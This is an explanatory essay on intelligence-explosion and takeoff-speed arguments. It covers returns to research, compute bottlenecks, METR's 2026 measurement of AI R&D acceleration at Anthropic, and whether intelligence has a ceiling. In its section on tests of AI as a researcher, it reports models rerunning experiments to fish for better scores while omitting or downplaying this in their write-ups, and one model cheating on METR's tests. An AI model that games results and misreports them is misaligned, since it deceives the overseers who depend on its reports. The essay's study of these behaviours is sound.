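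The estimate of the human brain's processing power affected when computers would reach human equivalence, but not the four years from then to infinity. Computers reach human equivalence around 2035 in the version of the essay that Hanson quoted in 1998, and in 2021 in the version that Papworth copied. The brain sizes of human ancestors were measured, but turning those measurements into returns on design effort takes a further assumption.

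The rest was assumption: that research goes as fast as the computers that carry it out, that a system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, and that the work needed for each doubling stays the same or grows only slowly. The choice of scale was also an assumption. Exponential growth in calculations per second can produce a straight line in chess ratings, because the ratings are roughly logarithmic. Of these assumptions, the one about how fast the work grows determines whether the curve explodes, keeps a steady pace or flattens out. Nobody in the exchanges from 1996 to 2014 measured that growth for AI research, though economists later estimated it for computer chips, and the philosopher David Thorstad used such estimates to argue against the premise.

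## What measurements say about takeoff speed

The economists were Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that doubling the density of a computer chip took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The figure became a central piece of data in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Thorstad doubts that their intelligence would then grow ever faster until it exceeded ours many times over. He gives five reasons:

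1. A claim this unusual starts with a low probability, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. Besides the chip figure, he cites new drugs. American regulators approved more than forty per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
3. One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of a program's work speeds up without limit and the rest does not, the program runs at most ten times as fast.
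4. Resources and physical laws set limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

He adds that fast growth would also have to last. A 1960 model of world population projected an infinite number of people by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

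The third and fourth reasons imply limits on growth but don't show that it would be small. Research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into a year. The second and fifth reasons matter more because they affect how much more work each improvement takes than the last.

### What the chip figures imply

Thorstad used the same data against Bostrom. Bostrom had supposed that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant design effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Recalcitrance would then fall in inverse proportion to capacity, and his equation would produce an explosion. Thorstad objected that design effort had risen eighteenfold and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. He concluded that recalcitrance has been rising and that, on Bostrom's own model, intelligence would grow slower than exponentially.

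The effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip did rise eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but this changes Bostrom's estimate less than it seems to. The number doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took about 15% more work than the one before. In the old doubling argument, k is the factor by which the work grows with each doubling, and any k below 2 leads to an explosion. Here k is about 1.15. Recalcitrance measures effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Since each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last, the effort per added transistor fell by more than 40% with every doubling, compared with the 50% that Bostrom assumed.

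So Thorstad's conclusion depends on his other objection. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of intelligence, as it adds points to a chess rating, then each new point takes 15% more effort than the last, and recalcitrance rises. Thorstad notes that transistor counts grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who measures intelligence by hardware has to explain what they mean by intelligence. But a rating scale is not obviously the right measure either, because the feedback loop depends on how much research a system can do, which points on a test don't measure.

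### Returns to research

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author answered Thorstad by separating two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version keeps the demanding growth assumptions that Thorstad attacked. The weak version requires only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argued that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Several of Thorstad's reasons do have less force against it. For example, a bottleneck that caps research at ten times its present speed rules out the strong version but not the weak one.

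For the strong version they relied on a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute (computing power). Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so r is another way of writing k. If automated researchers supply all the effort, and their output grows in step with software efficiency, the threshold is r = 1:

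| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| 5 (chips, from Bloom's figure) | 1.15 | 0.57 |

The model that researchers now use adds two complications. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets it out. Write S for the level of software and E for research effort, with a as a constant. Then

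dS/dt = a · E^λ · S^(1−β).

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Effort combines labour L and compute C as E = L^α · C^(1−α), where α is the weight of labour. Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S while C stays fixed. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if λα exceeds β. The ratio λα/β is r, adjusted because only labour grows.

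Nobody has measured r for AI research as a whole. Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and puts the probability that r is above 1 at about 60%. That figure follows from the choice of range, because Forethought spreads probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between the two ends, and about 58% of that scale lies above 1.

*Rebooting the Singularity* draws on 2024 estimates of r for several kinds of software by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Readers found errors in its first draft. The draft gave one 90% interval as 0.082 to 2.42, when the lower end should have been 0.82. It also took one central estimate from the wrong column, and the correction raised that estimate from 1.58 to 1.66. For linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, the draft gave 1.51. A reader pointed out that the median in the source's fuller statistical model is only 1.08,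 but the co-author preferred the simpler calculation because it depends less on the choice of model. After the corrections, the central estimates are still above 1, and the interval still includes values both below and above 1.

For language models, the usual method uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, and its central estimate of r is above 1. Using OpenAI's inputs instead gives a lower estimate. From late 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field improved about threefold a year. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort and staff one third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, and r is about 0.96. Only the labour third would grow by itself after automation, so the value that determines whether progress keeps accelerating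 is about 0.3, too low on this estimate to sustain an intelligence explosion.

Both methods have serious weaknesses. Counting language-model papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use "residual connections" that owe much to work on computer vision. Counting one company's inputs misses what the company learned from academic research, so it probably overstates how fast total effort grew and makes r too low. Both methods also assume that software efficiency has improved at a steady rate, but there is little evidence for this. And the equation comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, so applying it to a research workforce that grows a thousandfold within months means extrapolating far beyond the conditions those studies covered.

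One reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* also questioned whether more copies of an AI amount to more researchers. Human colleagues bring different training and ideas, he argued, while copies share the same blind spots. The co-author replied with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava. Each copy would be as good as Ava, whereas a company that hires more people has to take weaker candidates. The copies could also retrain and develop new ideas. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns after that. The paper assumes that research labour rises in proportion to the number of copies, and no experiment has tested this at scale.

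### Whether compute would hold research back

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and training takes compute. Ten thousand automated researchers who share the same chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists describe such cases with a production function in which one input can partly replace another. With equal shares, the speed of research is

(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

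where today's compute C and today's labour L both count as 1. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of C times L (economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case), and more labour always helps. Below zero there is a ceiling. If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and the speed approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that is 2⁵, or 32 times today's speed, however many researchers there are and however fast they think.

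| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, raised this objection using a ρ of about −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, research could never run even six times as fast as it does now, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone and gives a long list of replies. The manufacturing studies observed ratios of labour to capital that varied only about twofold, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.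 Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move towards zero.

Davidson's most substantial reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the input that was supposed to be fixed grows too. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson pointed out that the world's compute could support fewer of these near-frontier experiments over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments have not been a strict bottleneck so far, but it doesn't show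 how well small experiments could replace large ones if labour were almost free.

He himself guessed that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and he put the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. He thought compute would matter little in the early stages of an explosion. In the table, however, a thousandfold rise in labour already gives three times as much speed at ρ = 0 as at −0.2.

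A commenter on the post doubted the formula itself. It treats researchers and compute alike, so it also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed number of researchers. With ρ near −0.4, it implies that if today's AI companies had just one man with an abacus to do their calculations, switching to modern chips could speed up their work only a few times over. The commenter found this absurd and concluded that either the true value of ρ is much closer to zero or the function has the wrong shape.

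Whitfill, an economist at MIT, and Wu, at Yale, tried to measure substitution between compute and researchers directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If firms respond by using far more compute per researcher, the two are substitutes, but if they barely change the mix, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a value above 1 means there is no ceiling and a value below 1 means there is one.

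Two versions of the model gave opposite answers about whether research labour can replace compute. With plain compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, meaning labour could easily replace compute. When the input was instead the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

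The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. No firm published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so the data could hardly have shown firms changing it. They acknowledge that the second version's estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first version's estimate is also uncertain, because σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they recalculated the price of compute.

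### Forethought's simulation

Even if r is above 1, an explosion might be brief. Forethought therefore simulated how much progress would follow once AI can do all of a company's AI research. For concreteness it assumed that thirty AI systems, each as capable as a human researcher and thinking thirty times as fast, replace every researcher at the company. Compute stays fixed. Besides r, three inputs drive the result:

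- the immediate speed-up of software progress from automation, between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8;
- the distance to the limits of software, between 6 and 16 factors of ten in efficiency;
- the loss from parallel work.

Software efficiency has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to eleven days. In the simplest case, parallel work causes no loss and labour gets full weight, so λα is 1. If r stays at 1.2, each doubling then takes 89% as long as the last, and efficiency would become infinite after three and a half months. If λα is 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and efficiency would become infinite after eleven months. Forethought avoids infinities by lowering r a little with every doubling until r reaches zero at the assumed limit.

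Across thousands of runs with different inputs, the simulation gave a probability of about 60% that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The probabilities of compressing the same amounts into four months were 40% and 10%. These are years of total AI progress at recent rates. Half of that progress came from extra compute, so three such years equal six years of software progress. Compressing thirty years into one would require a new paradigm or limits that are still enormously far off.

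These results are much slower than the hours or days forecast on the forums, but they would still count as a hard takeoff if three or more years of progress are enough to carry AI from human level to far above it. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. One source for the speed-up was a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. The distance to the limits is largely guesswork. The simulation also sets ρ to zero, so it has no hard compute ceiling to slow progress, but it leaves out growth in compute, which would speed progress up.

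In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth in models like this one cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. If every training run took at least a week, for example, this could not happen. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so a takeoff could be fast even without a mathematical singularity.

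### How much AI already speeds up its own research

For a long time researchers had only models and historical data, but in 2026 they also gained direct evidence from inside a company. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, were at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and use of AI. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

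Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate with wide margins. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found growth 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

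Outsiders can't check the most important step, which is attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The removed material includes the reasons for that attribution, so for now readers have to rely on METR's judgment that those reasons are sound.

Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that capability depends on compute as well as software, so if compute has not sped up, software must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments have equal weight, labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine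 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the present figure at around ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

The calculation depends heavily on the substitution parameter ρ, which nobody has measured well. Her squaring rule assumes ρ = 0, so that threefold faster software progress would take nine times the labour, but at ρ = −0.4 it would take about 22 times. The staff reports don't add much support either. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in estimating their own speed-up.

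The amount of code written is also a poor measure of progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. But progress does not have to increase in proportion to code. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote that easier coding lets their product team test more ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before.

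A randomised trial avoids the problem of self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over working without AI is presumably larger, since both groups used AI. But the task was narrow and had a clear score, the kind of work where AI helps most.

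Tests of public models also show rapid progress. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. In METR's original plot, that length doubled every four months, or rose eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This growth is fast, but it is not a discontinuity, which would be a jump far above the earlier trend.

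### Tests of AI as a researcher

In the takeoff models, the feedback loop runs without people, so researchers have begun to test whether AI can carry a research project from the first idea to a finished result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the most demanding of these tests, which Epoch AI calls InnovationEval. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training method that human researchers had invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper on this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

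Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for slower training. It seems to have combined existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

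The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human paper. Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the original, but neither model fully solved the task. Models therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

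The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases this conclusion on early evidence from two case studies. It argues that AI research benchmarks contain only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, so good results on them are limited evidence about research in general.

AI has done much better on tasks that can be checked automatically. One popular contest is training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. The best known solution took 1.98 seconds on one graphics chip. Two other leading models failed to improve on it, but Fable 5 later did. METR's latest tests show the same divide between tasks that can be checked automatically and tasks that can't. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that the models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

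The divide matters because an automated research programme has to decide what to work on and notice when a result is wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee. Misreporting adds to the difficulty. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not give a reliable figure for the length of task it can manage. If people have to check every result, checking becomes the slow step in Thorstad's example.

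A doubling of progress at Anthropic can be consistent with these findings, because a company can gain a great deal from partial automation, in which AI writes code and runs experiments while people choose the questions. The simulations begin at a later stage, when people have stopped contributing, and no one has observed that stage.

### Experiments that could settle it

The acceleration measured at Anthropic doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, because automation speeds up research in either case. A year of progress at twice the old speed is compatible with both r = 0.8 and r = 2. The difference appears afterwards, when progress with fixed compute keeps speeding up if r is above 1 but slows as ideas become scarce if r is below 1. At Anthropic, people still do part of the work and the supply of compute has not stayed fixed, so the measured acceleration has several causes.

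Several proposed experiments would separate the causes:

- Give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. This would measure substitution directly, without relying on prices and headcounts. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials for this purpose.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, cheap experiments can replace expensive ones and compute is less of a bottleneck.
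- Hold the algorithm fixed and vary the training data, and then the reverse. If most past gains came from better data, automated work on algorithms may achieve less than the models assume.
- Repeat tests like InnovationEval with each new generation of models and with inventions they have not seen.

Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings over time would show which tasks still need people, and so where a bottleneck is likely. The first ratings are based on the raters' judgment.

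Scale is the main practical obstacle. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with academic partners, plans tests in which an agent improves real training pipelines using up to about 20,000 hours on high-end chips per run, several times what Epoch AI used. But testing whether a new algorithm works at the size of the largest models requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

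## Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

A fast takeoff would matter much less if it stopped just above the human level. The no-ceiling premise rules that out, but people on the forums often ran three claims together under it:

1. Machines can exceed the best humans.
2. Machines can exceed humans by as much as humans exceed other animals.
3. Greater intelligence brings proportionately greater power over the world.

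Each claim needs its own evidence. A chess program that beats every grandmaster supports the first claim. It doesn't support the second, because grandmasters can study its games and learn from them, or the third, because winning at chess gives the program no influence beyond the board.

### Goldfish, insects and fast dogs

The 1998 discussion was mostly about the second claim. Vinge had compared humans facing posthumans (the minds that would come after the singularity) to goldfish facing humans, "permanently clueless" about the world around them. He gave this as a reason nobody could know what life after the singularity would be like.

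Finney thought that such comparisons prove less than they seem to. An insect doesn't understand anything, but its instincts amount to a model of the world, and he argued that this model works reasonably well even when the world includes people. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including people, some of whom would catch them. Fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict the few things about posthumans that matter most to people, without being able to follow posthumans' thoughts. A weakness of this argument is that an insect's instincts fit the dangers its ancestors met, so a cockroach cannot foresee a new insecticide.

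Hanson denied that each mind can understand only minds near its own level. He pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and narrow ones, which can't. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans already have general minds, so someone could explain even a very strange mind to them in outline. He added that groups of people already run systems too complex for any one member to grasp.

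Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only intuition. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a less extreme possibility more plausible. A superhuman mind might be much like a person's at the top level, but with extraordinarily good intuition, because countless processes below awareness would sort vast amounts of information for it.

Hanson's argument is about comprehension, however, and a person can understand roughly how a grandmaster plays and still lose every game to them. Even if Hanson was right that humans could understand posthumans, posthumans might still be far more capable.

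Two other participants argued that speed alone would not produce such minds. Chislenko imagined that researchers could already model the mind of a small insect, and that forty years later they had a million times the memory and processing speed. "All we'll get is a lot of very fast insects," he wrote, unless somebody also found better designs. Vinge had given the example of a dog that thinks very fast, and More noted that it still couldn't play chess, solve differential equations or direct a film.

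It is hard to fully accept both Hanson's objection and the one about fast dogs. The dog example works only if minds differ in kind, so that some can never do certain tasks however long they work on them. But if such differences exist below the human level, more may exist above it. If Hanson is right that humans have already passed the last important threshold, a very fast human mind could eventually reach any result, and speed alone would make it much more capable.

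A person with enough paper could in principle carry out every step of any computer program by hand, but a large enough difference in speed is in practice a difference in ability. One high-end AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations in a second, which would take a person doing one operation a second more than thirty million years.

### Yudkowsky's scale

*My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes a diagram that Yudkowsky used in his lectures to illustrate the second claim. It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a long horizontal line, with the last two almost touching. He thought most people picture a scale that runs from the idiot to Einstein because they deal only with other humans. But the two men's brains have the same parts, their genes differ slightly at most, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius.

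Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to science fiction. At twelve he had read about the Jupiter Brain, a computer as big as a planet, and he expected to find something like that on the right. He admitted that this was reasoning from fictional evidence.

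Yudkowsky also had an argument based on evolution rather than fiction. Human brains evolved for hunting and for disputes over food, so they are poorly suited to science. A person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He compared Einstein's physics to building the fastest car ever made out of jelly. This is a good reason to expect that a mind designed for science could do better, but it doesn't show how much better.

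Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also argues that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation, because they started one soon after their ancestors became clever enough. It would be a coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum possible intelligence. This makes a ceiling exactly at the human level unlikely, but the ceiling could still be anywhere above that.

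The positions of the idiot and Einstein depend on what the line measures. Yudkowsky meant distance between brain designs. A reader on Overcoming Bias, where the post first appeared, remarked that he had undersold his point. Mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, the reader noted, so by this measure the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny too. The remark supports Yudkowsky's picture, but it also shows how little similar designs tell us about ability, since a mouse is far less capable than Einstein.

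If the line measures performance instead, the human range is wide. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected evidence that in some laboratories the most productive scientists produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. It also found that in one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the range is large compared with the space below it, but leaves open how far the space above it extends. A forum post, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, also argues that the evidence has not supported the small gap in Yudkowsky's diagram.

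A commenter discussing that post on LessWrong defended the narrow range. The commenter wrote that for abilities with an absolute scale, such as running speed, people three standard deviations above average are surprisingly often only two or three times as good as those equally far below it.

Both observations can be true, because small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and one wrong step ruins it. Someone who gets 90% of steps right completes 12% of such proofs, while someone who gets 99% right completes 82%. At 99.9% the figure is 98%, which leaves almost nothing to gain. But if the proofs take two hundred steps, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate from 13% to 82%. In this simple model, the ceiling on useful ability is much higher for long tasks.

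AI Impacts also explained why the differences in ability between people don't show how hard it is to exceed human intelligence. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, some of which affect the brain, so many of these differences may come from slight damage to a shared design. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

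### Three forms of superintelligence and the argument from hardware

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading group's summary of the chapter, sets out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system, as a vastly larger and better organised scientific community might.
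- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that it must be at least as fast as a human mind.

Vinge's weak superhumanity corresponds to the first form and his strong superhumanity to the third. Bostrom argued that each form could eventually build the other two, so in the long run all three could do the same things. More had doubted one part of this, that a fast mind could build a better one.

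The case that machines can go far beyond humans rests partly on physics. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while ordinary processors go through billions of cycles. Bostrom estimated that electronic components run ten million times faster than neurons, and that signals travel between them about two million times faster than in the brain. If thought also sped up ten million times, a machine could do a year of human thinking in about three seconds. Computers can also be larger than a skull, and their owners can copy and edit the software.

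The figures for the components are sound, but they do not determine the speed of thought, because a brain makes up for slow parts by running billions of them at once. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it examined about 200 million positions a second, far more than any person can, yet the match was close. Its speed made up for poorer judgment of each position. The advantage of fast parts depends on how many steps the software needs to do the same work.

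In 1998 Vinge himself imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why no singularity had happened. They cited "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Under this rule, each doubling of hardware power brings the same improvement, so hardware ten million times as powerful would bring about 23 such steps. Vinge stressed that he wasn't claiming the rule was true, but the figures about neurons and chips don't rule it out.

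The long record of human science is discouraging for the collective form. A commenter on the reading group's summary compared four lists of significant advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since scientists can read only so many papers.

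Another commenter, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiment had needed little more than a few wires. A few years later, a publishable one required a stack of precisely placed layers, and each of the commenter's own experiments had been harder than the one before. A machine collective might avoid problems of organisation by sharing memories directly, but it would still run out of easy discoveries.

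### How long machines took to cross the human range

If the village idiot and Einstein were close together in every relevant sense, a program that reached beginner's level at a task should soon pass the champion. AI Impacts checked this for several tasks. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the dates for chess. The other long studies are Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which covers labelling photographs.

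| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| Checkers | good amateur, 1952 | world class, 1994 | about 40 |
| Labelling photographs | untrained human | trained human | 3 |

The early dates are rough because few old programs have reliable ratings, but most of these crossings still took decades. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to reconcile the data with Yudkowsky's scale, which its author also found hard to reject. How long a crossing takes depends on how fast computers and algorithms improve as well as how wide the human range is, so much faster progress could bring much faster crossings.

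The years after chess programs overtook the best humans matter more to the question of a ceiling. The best program of July 2020 had a rating of 3558, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. Under the formula behind these ratings, a player who trails by d points can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. For a gap of 676 points that is about 0.02, or two draws and 48 losses in fifty games. The best human ever was about as far above an ordinary professional as the program was above the best human. Programs and people mostly play in separate rating pools, so the comparison between them is approximate. AI Impacts knew of no upper limit to chess performance that the programs were approaching.

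Go programs improved faster still. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human player. By October a new version, trained only by playing against itself, had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. On the chess rating scale, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months. Because the new version did not learn from human games, the level of human play did not limit what it could learn.

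Some games have a ceiling that humans can reach. Two careful children can play noughts and crosses perfectly. In 2007 researchers solved checkers, showing that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no intelligence can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent. The claim that there is room for skill above the human level is true of chess and Go but not of noughts and crosses.

### Mathematics in 2026

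Games have fixed rules and a score. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because no human has solved them, often despite generations of trying.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

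The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers had isolated the statement of the hypothesis from the rest of the code, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved this statement. Several checking programs, written independently in different languages, then accepted the whole proof. Sutherland, at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without error.

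The proof was a joint effort. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It was also one of many results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

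djbinder found no evidence that machines are mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which takes more patience than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Most of those results are general proofs, and each took on average about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary subscriber.

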